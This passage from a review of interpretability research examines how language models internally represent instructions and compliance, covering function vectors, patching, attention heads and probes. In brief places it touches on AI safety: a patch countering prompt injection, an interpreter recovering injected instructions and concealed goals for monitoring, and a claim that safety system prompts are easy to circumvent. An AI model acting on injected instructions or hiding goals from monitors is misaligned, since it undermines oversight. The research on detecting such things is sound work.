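To test whether the state depends on wording, the researchers produced 200 paraphrases of each instruction. A linear probe identified the task from the last-token state with over 98% accuracy. This is only limited evidence that the state doesn't depend on the instruction's form, because all the paraphrases are written instructions and most rewordings of "state whether it can fly" will still mention flying, which a probe could detect.

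### Selecting later circuits

Bigoulaeva and colleagues then looked at how the rest of the model uses the instruction. In the 1B models, they traced the routes by which each token's information reaches the output, following each attention head to the token it attends to most. They kept the routes that placed the correct answer among the top 100 tokens on their own. In most cases, more of these routes started at the instruction's last token than at any other token they examined.

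The exception was the two-sentence instruction "Given an animal, state whether or not it can fly. Print 'yes' or 'no'." For this instruction, the vector from the full stop after "fly" was the most effective at starting the task. The model seems to gather the rule as soon as the text states a complete one, even if the instruction continues.

In the earliest layers, the heads active along these routes were nearly the same for three of the four adjective and animal tasks, but in later layers they differed between tasks. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that instruction vectors act as "circuit selectors", meaning that shared early components build the vector and the vector determines which later components process the query. This would fit the finding that a function vector triggers a task without carrying it out. But the tracing involves no intervention, so it shows that the later heads vary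 with the instruction without establishing that the vector is the cause.

Post-training does not create the underlying representation, since the probe also separated the tasks in base models, where pairs of layers interacted in the same way. Bigoulaeva and colleagues have mixed evidence for their further claim that post-training is indispensable for the selecting role. In the 7B models, patching had larger effects after post-training. For the metaphor task, the best patch raised the correct answer's logit by 0.55 in the base model, 2.6 after SFT and 4.11 after DPO. But logits can rise for many tokens at once, and by reciprocal rank the base model gained slightly more than the post-trained models. In the 1B models, the only ones whose routes they traced, the logit gains on this task fell from 5.49 in the base model to 3.16 after SFT and 2.77 after DPO.

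Stolfo and colleagues' results suggest a more limited role for post-training. Vectors from the post-trained Gemma 2 models also steered the corresponding base models, and they steered the 2B base model better than its own vectors did. A base model can therefore act on such a vector without post-training. Post-training seems, at least in the 2B model, to produce a more effective vector from the same written instruction.

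### What the order of the prompt guarantees

When the instruction comes first, the state at its last token is the same for every query, because a token cannot attend to later ones. This is true of any transformer with this restriction, even an untrained one. The content-independence of Bigoulaeva and colleagues' vectors at that token therefore follows from the architecture and is not evidence about what the model has learned. Their patching results are informative because they concern the vector's effect on how the model later processes a query.

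The other informative case is a prompt that puts the content before the instruction. The last token can then attend to both, and could mix them inseparably. Variengien and Winsor studied this case in *Look Before You Leap* (2023), using 15 retrieval tasks and 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. A typical prompt is a short story followed by a question about it. They took the last token's residual stream from a run on story 1 with question 1 and put it into a run on story 2 with question 2.

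In Pythia-2.8B, when the last token's state was patched before layer 13, the model still answered question 2 about story 2. A patch at layer 16 made it answer question 1 about story 2, as accurately as in an ordinary run. A patch after layer 27 made it give the answer to question 1 about story 1. The last token's state thus carries the question in the middle layers and the answer in the late ones. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, the probability of the answer to question 1 about story 2 was at least 70% of the probability that the model normally gives a correct answer.

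This is good evidence of content-independence, because the patched state could have carried over story 1 along with the question. It may have held traces of that story, but later layers still applied the question to a different one. Patching also worked between prompts that put the question first and prompts that put it last. Variengien and Winsor used it to counter a simple prompt injection. On stories containing a distracting instruction, a patch from one trusted prompt raised Pythia-12B's accuracy from 15.5% to 97.5%.

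The components that retrieved the answer were much less general. Some attention heads in Pythia-2.8B helped retrieve the city only when it had a particular name, such as Cusco. In Shea's terms, a reusable representation of the question triggered partly content-specific processing.

*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) identifies a more exact way a model can represent a rule. An attention head computes a search vector at the current token, compares it with a key vector at each earlier token, and attends most to the best matches. When Llama-70B reads a list followed by a request to find the fruit, the search vectors of a few heads in its middle layers act as a test for whether an item is a fruit. When the researchers moved these vectors into a run with a different list and a request for a vehicle, the model's preferred item became the fruit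 in the new list in about 86% of cases.

The vectors also transferred across list formats and languages. The same heads worked almost as well for requests to find a person of a given profession (84%), but did worse with nationalities (50%) and failed with rhymes (4%). The heads seem to handle rules about meaning, but not every rule for choosing an item.

Transfer was poor when the question came before the list. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that the model then relies more on checking each item as it reads it and storing the result at that item's tokens. Each stored result combines a particular rule with a particular item, so it is closer to a conjunctive code than to a portable rule. The same model can therefore represent a rule separately from the content or combined with it, depending on which it reads first. Order may not always matter this much, since Variengien and Winsor's transfers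 worked across both orders. However, Variengien and Winsor replaced the whole state of the last token, while Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced only the search vectors of selected heads.

### The layer at which later tokens have read the instruction

In *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, Pola and Balasubramanian (2025) looked for the layer at which a model stops reading an instruction and starts carrying it out. Their prompts for Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters also put the content before the instruction. One prompt contains "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange", followed by a request for the value of "glyph". Working one layer at a time, they replaced the states at the word "glyph" with those from a run where the request was for "fruit", and counted how often the answer changed from "sigma" to "orange".

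Replacing a word's state in the early layers usually flipped the answer, as expected, because a change so near the input amounts to editing the prompt. Beyond a certain layer, which Pola and Balasubramanian call the onset, the replacement had almost no effect. In the 8B model, replacing the last token's state began to change answers only after the onset, and never did so as often as the early replacements had. The onset came at a similar depth in tasks with two steps, such as looking up a value and returning its first letter.

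The paper treats the onset as the point where execution begins. The experiment more directly shows when the rest of the prompt stops depending on the keyword's own state, presumably because later tokens already contain the relevant information from it. Computation on the instruction could start before or after that. The choice of swaps is also a problem, because exchanging "glyph" for "fruit" changes the item requested but not the rule, "return the value of this field". Only one of the three basic tasks changes the operation itself, from giving a word's first letter to giving its last. All the two-step tasks change only the item, so their similar onset doesn't show that a more complex rule forms as early as a simple one.

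### Recovering instructions from the response

A rule has to keep its influence while the model writes. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tested whether instructions can still be read from the model's internal states during writing. They recorded the middle-layer states of Qwen3.5-9B over the last 128 tokens of its response and fed them to a copy of the model with small trained additions. This interpreter, called PRISM, receives neither the prompt nor the response as text, and lists the instructions it detects in the states.

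On 1,000 test prompts of kinds absent from its training, PRISM recovered 76.7% of the instructions on average. It recovered 97.7% for simple requests, 68.5% for prompts with an injected instruction, and 64.6% for prompts with a concealed goal. Its hallucination rate, the share of listed items with no support anywhere in the prompt or the response, was 2.0%. This low rate partly reflects a lenient standard, since a plausible guess based on the response would count as supported.

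GPT-5.5 correctly guessed 59.0% of the instructions from the text of the response alone. Gressel and colleagues also recomputed the states while preventing the response tokens from attending to the prompt, and PRISM's coverage fell to 53.8%. Coverage of concealed goals fell the most, from 64.6% to 32.8%. So the states normally contain information about the instructions that the response doesn't reveal, although some of the drop may have occurred because the interpreter was given an unfamiliar kind of state.

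PRISM shows that several instructions can be read at once, which is the weakest sense of representing a rule. A nine-billion-parameter interpreter could read rules from a conjunctive code as well as from an additive one, so recovering them does not show which code the model uses. PRISM's list also does not distinguish the instructions a model is following from those it has only read. Qwen3.5-9B complied with none of 1,500 harmful requests from one benchmark, yet PRISM recovered 61.5% of the harmful instructions. PRISM can therefore give a monitor useful evidence that an injected command has reached the model, but not that the model is obeying it.

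### How system prompts change the processing of a query

A system prompt, the block of instructions that a developer places before the user's message, is the most common case of an instruction that comes first. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, measured how 20 system prompts changed the states of 17 post-trained models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 100 general queries. They put the token states at one layer into a matrix *X* without the system prompt and *Y* with it, subtracted each column's mean, and computed centred kernel alignment (CKA):

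CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

A value of 1 means the tokens have the same geometric relations to one another under both conditions. Usama and Chang counted a layer as changed if the average fell below 0.95. In the 14 models of up to 14 billion parameters, prompts that assigned a persona changed 50% of layers, and format prompts changed 45%. Safety prompts, such as an instruction to refuse requests about violence, changed only 7%, close to the 5% for minimal prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant". Yet a linear probe could tell the five categories of prompt apart at every layer, with 97.8% accuracy on average. Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety instructions without acting on them deeply, and suggest that this is why such instructions are easy to circumvent.

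That conclusion doesn't follow from the measurements. Suppose a system prompt adds the same vector *r* to the state of every token in the query. CKA subtracts the column means, which removes *r* completely, so the score stays at exactly 1. This is a purely additive code, and it resembles deliberate steering. A probe would detect *r* easily, and later layers could act on it. A cleanly separate rule would therefore produce both high CKA and accurate probing.

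The queries were also general questions about facts, reasoning and writing, so a rule about refusing violent requests was barely relevant to them. A fair test of such a rule would need requests that trigger it. The causal check did not provide one, since it measured how much code the models wrote in response to ten programming requests. In 16 of the 17 models, restoring the no-prompt states in the five most changed layers altered the output more than restoring them in the five least changed layers. This result links the most changed layers to the format of the output, but it does not show that they affect safety.

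The persona and format results are easier to interpret because these prompts changed the relations among the tokens, which a single vector shared by all tokens cannot do. At least part of such a rule must therefore affect some tokens differently from others. For example, when the question comes before the list, Llama-70B marks each matching item.

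## Whether instructions and examples of a task share one representation

"Give the antonym" and "hot: cold, fast: slow" convey the same rule. If a model represents the rule independently of how it is presented, both prompts should produce the same internal state, or at least states that later layers use in the same way. Three research groups have tested this, and their main results seem to disagree, mostly because they chose attention heads differently. One found that instructions and examples rely on mostly different heads. Another found that the two kinds of prompt share 73% of the heads whose output names the task. The third found that function vectors change almost completely with the format of the question, while vectors from other heads stay much the same.

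### The same search with instructions and with examples

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025), Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues applied Todd and colleagues' search for function-vector heads to written instructions. Todd's group made uninformative prompts by shuffling the answers in the examples. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so Davidson and colleagues replaced it with random tokens, the start of a Wikipedia passage, or an instruction for another task, all of similar length and probability to the original. For example, "Create an opposing term" became "Based in Toledo ," or "Change to past state".

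They did this for about 50 simple tasks, building each task's vector from the model's top 20 heads. Adding these vectors a third of the way through the layers raised accuracy on prompts containing only the query from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. The post-trained Llama models they studied most closely reached 83–85% with a written instruction in the prompt, so the vectors reproduce much of an instruction's effect but not all of it.

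The top 20 attention heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples shared seven heads in the 3B Llama models and four in the 8B models. Two random sets of this size would share less than one head on average, so the overlap is real. But if both kinds of prompt used a single mechanism, most of the heads should appear in both sets. Noise in the search is unlikely to explain the difference, because the highest-ranked heads changed little with the length of the instructions or the type of uninformative text. The top 20 heads also had effects two to five times larger with examples than with instructions. Davidson and colleagues infer that models spread the processing of an instruction over more heads, so a cut-off at 20 would miss more of it.

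Davidson and colleagues tested whether the attention heads chosen with instructions and those chosen with examples are interchangeable. They built mixed vectors by choosing heads with one kind of prompt and recording those heads' outputs on the other. Every mixed vector did worse than its unmixed counterparts, but in most comparisons the loss was smaller for heads chosen with instructions and recorded on examples than for the reverse. Heads unrelated to either kind of prompt gave no improvement. The researchers conclude that instructions use heads that play a minor part in learning from examples, while the main example heads are less useful for instructions.

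The effects of individual heads support this asymmetry less clearly. In the post-trained 8B model, the instruction heads had an average effect of 0.0037 on example prompts, about twice the 0.0019 that the example heads had on instruction prompts. But the example heads also had larger effects on their own prompts than the instruction heads had on theirs. The instruction heads had 25% of the example heads' effect on example prompts, while the example heads had 28% of the instruction heads' effect on instruction prompts. In the other three models, the example heads lead by more on this relative measure. The two sets can partly replace each other, but which is the better replacement depends on the measure. Both sets also include the four to seven shared heads, which may account for much of the transfer.

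Adding both vectors at the same layer raised accuracy above that of either vector alone in three of the four main models. This might be because each vector carries information the other lacks, or because adding a larger vector works better. To control for size, Davidson and colleagues added the same vector twice, and in some models and tests this worked about as well as adding the two different vectors. Doubling matched the combination less often when they tested a vector on the other kind of prompt, or chose the best layer for each model. The two vectors probably carry some different information, but the experiment does not show how much.

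The researchers also extracted vectors from four versions of OLMo-2 7B, released at successive stages of training. Vectors from examples worked at every stage. Vectors from instructions were weaker in the base model, improved after fine-tuning on example answers and again after training on preferences, and barely changed after the final reinforcement learning. The model's accuracy with written instructions was 82% before post-training and 83–84% at every later stage. Post-training made the rule easier to extract as a vector without making the model much better at following these simple instructions. As in Stolfo and colleagues' experiments, some vectors from post-trained models also steered their base models. They worked well in three base models but helped little or not at all in the Llama 3.2 models.

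### Heads whose output names the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, chose heads by reading their outputs as words. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final decoding step to a vector from an earlier point. Normally, the model normalises the last layer's vector *h* and multiplies it by a matrix *W* that has one row for each token:

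scores = *W* · norm(*h*)

A token's score is high when the vector points in that token's direction. Replacing *h* with a single head's output shows which tokens would score highest if that output went straight to the final step. The logit lens adds no trained parameters, so, unlike a probe, it cannot learn to pick out the rule from indirect cues.

Yang and colleagues use the term "lexical task heads" for attention heads that favour words related to the task. In Llama 3.1 8B, one such head favoured "opposite" and "reverse" after the instruction "The antonym of push is". Another favoured "cities" after the examples "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:", although that word isn't in the prompt. Across 17 simple tasks, an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same whether the prompt used instructions or examples.

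The threshold for counting a head is lenient. The researchers listed words that describe each task, such as "opposite", "opposing" and "reverse" for antonyms. A head qualified for one style of prompt if at least one of its top ten tokens was on the list for at least 10% of the prompts. It could therefore produce only unrelated words for 90% of the prompts in each style and still count as shared. Matches would rarely occur by chance, since ten tokens are a tiny fraction of the model's vocabulary, but a stricter threshold could change the 73% overlap. Yang and colleagues show that fewer heads qualify under stricter settings, but this doesn't establish how the overlap would change.

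The instruction prompts may not all contain instructions. Many of those shown in the paper are sentence openings such as "The capital city of Japan is", which a base model can complete without following a command. But each task has five or six templates, and only one is a sentence opening. The rest are questions, labels such as "Country -> Capital", and commands such as "Output the antonym of the word in the question", so the overlap is not a result about sentence completion alone. Still, if each template supplied an equal share of the prompts, a head that named the task only after sentence openings would pass the 10% threshold.

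The patching experiments are better evidence. Yang and colleagues averaged the lexical heads' outputs over many prompts, scaled them, and patched them into a bare query such as "Japan:". The average outputs from instructions and from examples had similar effects, and so did those from differently worded instructions. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not make the model name the country's capital. Patching recovered 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task.

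Instructions and examples may often share only a representation of the kind of answer required, while the model's existing associations supply the rest of the rule. For 11 of the 17 tasks, the word list mainly names a category of answer, such as a city, a company, a sport or the French language. A signal for "city" may be enough for the model to answer "Tokyo" when given "Japan", just as a vector that carries only the permitted labels can restore much of a sentiment task. "Opposite" is better evidence of an abstract rule, because it describes how the answer relates to the input.

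Two prompts can also produce the same signal at different strengths, which would help explain why models are sensitive to wording. Prompts that led to correct answers tended to activate more lexical heads, and more strongly. Given "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model output "America" instead of the intended "Dodge". The second pair fits both "name the maker" and "name the country", and ambiguous pairs like this weakened the heads for the maker and strengthened those for the country. Scaling up the heads for the intended task corrected some of the failed prompts. On a longer task, moderately strengthening the "Python" heads made the model complete JavaScript prompts in Python 90% of the time, but too much strengthening made it repeat the word "Python".

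The logit lens detects only representations that line up with words, so it would miss any like the function vectors that Nadaf found effective but could decode only into incoherent words. Yang and colleagues compared their lexical heads with the top 20 function-vector heads in Llama 3.1 8B and found little overlap. Their 73% and Davidson and colleagues' four heads out of 20 therefore mostly describe different parts of the model.

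### One rule in three formats

*Causality ≠ Invariance*, by Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, tests a different change of form, in the format of the examples themselves. All of its prompts use examples to show the task, so it doesn't directly test written instructions. The examples were open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, or multiple-choice questions in English. They covered seven rules, which the paper calls concepts, including antonym, plural and past tense. The paper tested four models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

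Function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts for the same rule were nearly orthogonal. The vectors still grouped by format when the model had to write out the chosen word instead of its letter, so the use of letters as multiple-choice answers may not fully explain the difference.

Opiełka and colleagues then selected heads by representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. For each head, they computed the cosine similarity between its outputs for every pair of prompts in a set of 1,050. A head's score is the rank correlation between these similarities and an ideal pattern, which has a 1 for every pair with the same rule, whatever the format, and a 0 for every other pair. A high-scoring head tends to give more similar outputs for an English antonym prompt and a multiple-choice antonym prompt than for an antonym prompt and a plural prompt. The sum of the top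 heads' outputs is a concept vector. In all four models, none of the top five heads by this score were among the top five by causal effect.

The researchers compared the two kinds of vector using prompts that mixed examples of one rule with examples of English-to-French translation. After antonym and translation examples, Llama 3.1 70B assigned a 49% probability to the French "salé" as the answer to "salty", and 2% to the antonym "sweet". The table shows which next tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points, when the researchers added an antonym vector from each format.

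| Format of the examples behind the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" begin *sucré* and *doux*, French words for "sweet", so the function vector from French examples carried the antonym rule but also pushed the model towards French. The one from multiple-choice examples mainly reproduced the format. The concept vector favoured "sweet" each time. In prompts with Spanish words, concept vectors from English examples made the model more likely to give the Spanish antonym, so they seem to represent the relation, while the prompt determines the language.

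However, concept vectors had almost no effect on a query without examples, so they could strengthen a rule that the prompt already conveyed but could not introduce one. They also had a smaller effect than function vectors when the format stayed the same. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the heads that represent a rule most abstractly are mostly not the ones that make the model carry it out.

The near-orthogonal function vectors are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they appear. Suppose each function vector is the sum of a rule part of length 1 and a format part of length 3, with all the different parts at right angles. Two vectors for the same rule in different formats then have a cosine of 1/10, and two vectors for different rules in the same format have a cosine of 9/10. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of question did have an average cosine of 0.90. Opiełka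 and colleagues argue that a shared rule should show up in the cosine, but a rule part this small could be identical in every format and barely affect the cosine between formats. Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing rules would be a better test.

Some causal evidence points to a partly shared representation. When the researchers patched single heads' outputs from multiple-choice prompts into disrupted open-ended English prompts, the most effective head raised the correct answer's probability by 0.23 on average. In the other direction, the best head raised it by only 0.02. This search again found function-vector heads and no concept heads. These heads' outputs can therefore work across formats despite their low similarity, though not equally well in both directions.

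Nadaf's results also suggest that cosine similarity is a poor measure of shared function. He took function vectors from examples in one template, such as "antonym(X) =", and tested them in another, such as "What is the antonym of X?". In the base Llama 3.1 8B model, antonym vectors reached 74% accuracy with either the original template or a new one, while English-to-Spanish vectors fell from 83% to 66%. Once the rule was known, the cosine between two templates' vectors added almost nothing to predictions of whether one would work with the other. Switching between these templates is an easier test than switching to multiple choice, because every template names the rule.

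### How the choice of heads changes the result

In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) kept the form of the prompt fixed and varied how they chose the heads. Using written instructions from Davidson and colleagues' data, they compared patching with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the answer to estimate how much each part of the model contributed to it. They gave a head a high score if its attention to the words that define the task, such as "country" in "Predict the country of the capital city", contributed strongly to the answer.

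The two methods selected mostly different heads for the same instructions. When Pham and colleagues used one set of 20 heads for all tasks, relevance propagation gave vectors up to 19 percentage points more accurate than the other method's. Only the heads it selected could meaningfully reproduce capitalisation and translation. When they chose a separate set for each task, the two methods performed about equally well. Accuracy also rose by up to 16 points when they added each head's average output back at its original location instead of adding the sum at one layer.

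If two largely different sets of heads can trigger the same task from the same instruction, finding different heads for instructions and examples does not prove that the model represents the rule differently, because both sets could write similar information into the residual stream. But Pham and colleagues' result does not account for the difference that Davidson and colleagues found, because Davidson and colleagues used the same method for both kinds of prompt. At the least, instructions and examples depend on different heads when researchers test the heads one at a time.

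A difference in method also helps explain why this finding differs from Yang and colleagues' results. Davidson and colleagues ranked each head by its separate effect at normal strength, whereas Yang and colleagues patched a group of lexical heads together and scaled up their outputs. A group can have a large joint effect even if each head has little effect alone, so lexical heads can be absent from the top 20 and still restore a task together. The boundaries of all these groups are also partly arbitrary. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) describes the score behind concept vectors as a continuous ranking of every head with no built-in threshold, and causal effects have no built-in threshold either.

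The results therefore conflict less than they appear to. They are evidence against the strictest version of form-independence, in which the same few heads write the same vector however the prompt conveys the rule. A weaker version fits them better: the prompt's form determines much of the computation, but some heads produce a similar signal for instructions and examples. The evidence for that shared signal comes mainly from Yang and colleagues and is clearest for simple tasks that can be described in a word or two. Concept vectors have not yet been tested in the same way, because they have been derived only from examples.

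Researchers disagree about how much the model relies on the shared signal. Yang and colleagues argue that lexical heads guide later heads to the right answer, while Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the most abstract heads might be only a backup circuit. The two groups may have studied different heads, and the recovery range of 10% to 90% suggests that the model's reliance on the signal varies by task. Even 90% recovery shows only that amplifying the signal can be enough to trigger a task. Removing the lexical heads during ordinary runs and comparing how much accuracy falls with instructions and with examples would show more directly whether both kinds of prompt depend on those heads.

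## Whether one internal signal tracks compliance with every rule

A model can represent the rule "answer in JSON" and still write broken JSON. So besides representing particular rules, it might also represent whether its answer follows, or will follow, whichever rule applies. This signal could be the same for JSON, word limits and banned words, even if the model represents those rules in unrelated ways. A single monitor could then warn of failures on instructions its builders never anticipated.

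Obeying a rule also differs from being able to report it. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without five common ingredients, such as garlic and butter. The share of fully compliant answers rose from 4% to about 90%. But when Agarwal asked the model which ingredients it avoids, it named fewer of the five than before training. The average number named fell from 0.48 to 0.16 or 0.07, depending on the training method.

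To find a compliance signal, researchers have to keep the rule fixed and compare cases where the model obeys it with cases where it fails to. Comparing prompts with and without the rule can only show how the model represents the rule.

### Predicting success before the answer begins

Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, looked for a signal that tracks compliance with every rule in a model's state before it starts to answer. They applied five rules from IFEval to the same 100 requests, so that rule and content varied independently. They call the content, such as writing a CV, a "task" and the rule, such as including a keyword, an "instruction type". Their finding that the signal generalises to unseen tasks means that it works for new content under familiar rules.

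They let each model answer, checked whether the answer complied, and trained linear probes to predict compliance from the earlier state. They scored the probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen prompt that the model obeyed than to a randomly chosen prompt that it disobeyed. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

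The probes had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.88 on new content but only 0.50 to 0.56 on new rules, and they still failed to transfer when the researchers widened the test to 25 rules. AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks the prompts, so a badly placed threshold can't explain the low scores on new rules.

Moving the model's state along the probe's direction raised the success rate by a few percentage points, more than moving it in a random direction, without making the answers worse. Heo and colleagues also found that a prompt's position along this direction was more closely linked to its phrasing than to the difficulty of the request or the rule.

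The link to phrasing suggests that the probe may measure how strongly the model represents a particular rule. A poorly worded request for JSON may produce only a weak representation of that rule, as with Yang and colleagues' lexical task heads. A probe that measures its strength would then predict broken JSON on any topic, but not violations of a word limit. This would produce the pattern Heo and colleagues found even if the model had no general compliance signal.

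### What else a successful probe may be reading

A probe can also score well on new content by detecting only which rule a prompt contains. Suppose a model follows rule A on 90 of 100 prompts and rule B on 30 of 100. A probe that gives every A prompt one score and every B prompt a lower one has an AUROC of about 0.81 across both rules combined, but 0.5 within each rule. Its AUROC would also be 0.5 on any new rule if it gave all of that rule's prompts the same score. A high AUROC on new content is therefore evidence of a compliance signal only to the extent that it stays high within each rule.

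Agarwal's probes show how large this effect can be. They used a model's state before it wrote the recipe to predict which of the five ingredients it would leave out. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time, compared with 65.0% for always giving the more common answer. But a predictor that used only each ingredient's overall rate of omission scored 77.4%. Almost all of the best probe's gain over this predictor came from soy sauce and sugar. The model's own list of the ingredients it would use was a better predictor than the probe, at 87.8%.

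A probe trained to detect compliance could also be using answer length as a shortcut. In IFEval, answers that break the rule tend to be longer than answers that follow it, and a model's state at the end of the prompt already contains information about how long the answer will be. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small nonlinear probes on that state and found strong correlations between predicted and actual length in post-trained models. The correlations remained positive on a second dataset.

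Probes can also read some information from an untrained network. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) probed eight pretrained models for two properties of geometric constraints. For one property, the probes scored 0.718–0.739 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each class equal weight, compared with 0.676–0.690 on networks with random weights. For the other, pretraining added 0.174–0.220. Without this comparison, a high score is weak evidence of what a model has learned.

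Signals for factual correctness appear to generalize more widely than signals for compliance. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions to predict whether a model's answer would be right before it answered. The probes also worked on other, varied datasets of factual questions. But all of these datasets ask the model to recall a fact, so the content changed while the rule stayed the same. The result is therefore similar to Heo and colleagues' success in generalizing across content, and it does not contradict their failure to generalize across rules.

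### Specialist and general probes

Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, used nine rules to test for a universal signal of compliance, ranging from character counts and valid JSON to topic, sentiment and formality. They trained specialist probes on each rule to distinguish answers that comply from those that don't, and general probes on all nine rules together. The table gives the probes' mean accuracy over all layers and token positions for some of the rules. Chance accuracy is 0.5.

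| Probe | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character count | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| JSON format | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Sentiment | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Topic | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Average of all nine specialists | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| General | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Rocchetti and Ferrara take the general probe's lower accuracy as evidence against a universal mechanism, but the gap is small or absent for some rules. The general probe has a higher average than the topic specialist in all three models, and it equals or beats the sentiment specialist in two. It scores 4 to 8 points below the average specialist. These averages understate the difference because they include tokens before the answer, where every probe is at chance. If the three groups of tokens in the study count equally, the gap at the later tokens is about 1.5 times as large.

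This comparison is a weak test of whether the rules share a signal, because a general probe can do well even if they don't. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for success on each of the nine rules to have its own direction, at right angles to the others. If it does, the sum of the nine directions is a single probe that works for every rule.

Testing a probe on a rule it wasn't trained on is more informative. In Llama, the topic probe reached 0.78 to 0.87 on sentiment and on banned words, but many other pairs of rules transferred poorly. The paper infers that models share skills among related rules. Topic and sentiment, for example, both require judging whether a text fits a description.

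In a further test, the researchers removed one rule's information and measured the damage to another rule's probe. They trained a linear probe for the first rule, deleted its direction from the model's states, trained another on what was left, and continued until accuracy fell below 0.55. Then they ran the second rule's probe on the reduced states and computed

normalised drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − 0.5)

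A fall from 0.9 to 0.7 gives 0.5 because the probe has lost half of its advantage over chance. Only a few pairs of rules showed large drops, and the effect often ran in only one direction. In Llama, removing the information for sentiment or for banned words damaged the topic probe. Removing the general probe's information barely affected most specialist probes, so most of what they use lies outside the directions that work for all the rules at once.

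The test that Rocchetti and Ferrara call causal establishes only what the probes depend on. The models generated nothing from the altered states, so the test can't show whether erasing the information for one rule would make them obey another less well. Some of the asymmetry could also come from the method, because erasing a rule removes more of the space when it takes more rounds.

The researchers conclude that following instructions is "skillful coordination of diverse linguistic capabilities". The transfer results and the removal test fit that description better than they fit a single compliance signal. However, Llama had both the best general probe and, for most rules, the clearest separation between constrained answers and open-ended text. The researchers attribute this to larger models organising their separate skills better, but a partly shared signal in Llama would produce much the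 same results. The separation may also partly reflect format, because the open-ended text lacked the chat format of the other prompts.

### Whether the signal exists before the answer

The two studies seem to contradict each other about when compliance can be predicted. Heo and colleagues could predict it before the model had written anything. Rocchetti and Ferrara found prediction accuracy near 0.5 at every token between the prompt and the answer. Accuracy rose sharply once the answer began and peaked at its end. Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that models monitor compliance as they write and do not plan it in advance.

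The appendix resolves this conflict by explaining how the researchers obtained the answers. They assembled a fixed pool of answers from four language models and existing text collections, then ran each prompt and answer through the tested model in one pass. The tested models therefore did not write answers during the experiment. For wrong answers, the researchers used correct answers to a different version of the same request. For example, they used a 20-word sentence as a failed response to a request for five words.

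The chance-level accuracy just before the answer is no evidence against planning. A token can't attend to later ones, so the model's state at that point is the same whether the researchers have put a right or a wrong answer after it. With equal numbers of each, no probe could beat chance there, even on a model that plans every response in full. Heo and colleagues, by contrast, took their labels from the model's own behaviour, which its earlier state can influence.

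The accuracy of 0.85–0.95 during the answer shows that a model's states can distinguish text that meets a rule from text that doesn't. A probe often can't do this from the answer alone, because the swaps make a positive review right after one prompt and wrong after another. But the answers were supplied, so the result doesn't show that a model tracks its own compliance. For four of the rules, including character count, accuracy also passed 0.9 within the first layers, before the model has done much processing of the request. The probes may have picked up regularities in how the pool was put together, and testing networks with random weights would help settle whether they did.

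Evidence from models' own answers supports an early signal of compliance for some rules. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions in exactly three bullet points, or in JSON with given fields. They trained probes on the state at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the output would follow the format, and let the probes predict only when confident. For JSON, the predictions were right at least 84% of the time, but they covered more than 8% of prompts in only two of the three datasets and none in the third. The probes had some signal to detect, though its strength is hard to judge from the 84% figure without knowing how often the model failed.

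The timing probably depends on the rule. A rhyme has to constrain the words that lead up to it, and *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found information about the rhyming word concentrated at the end of the previous line and at the line break, before the new line begins. In ordinary text, the same kind of information faded with distance. A length limit requires both a target and a running count. *LARFT* (2026) tested for these separately, with one probe at the first generated token and another at the last, and found that the count was readable from the second layer onwards. A ban on commas needs no plan, since the model can obey it one word at a time.

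It is also hard to measure how a signal changes as the model writes. Dong and colleagues trained probes to predict which animal a story would feature and whether an answer would be correct. The probes were accurate at the start, worse in the middle and better again near the end. They suggest that the model begins with an outline, concentrates on local word choice and then returns to the larger plan. But they trained the probes on states from the prompt, so the dip could mean that the information took a different form in the middle of the answer. A probe trained on states from the middle might still have found it.

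### What a failed probe rules out

When a probe fails on a new rule, the direction it learned doesn't separate compliance from noncompliance with that rule at that layer and token. A shared signal could still exist elsewhere or in a nonlinear form. It could also exist at the same layer and token but be too weak relative to the rule-specific signals for the probe to isolate.

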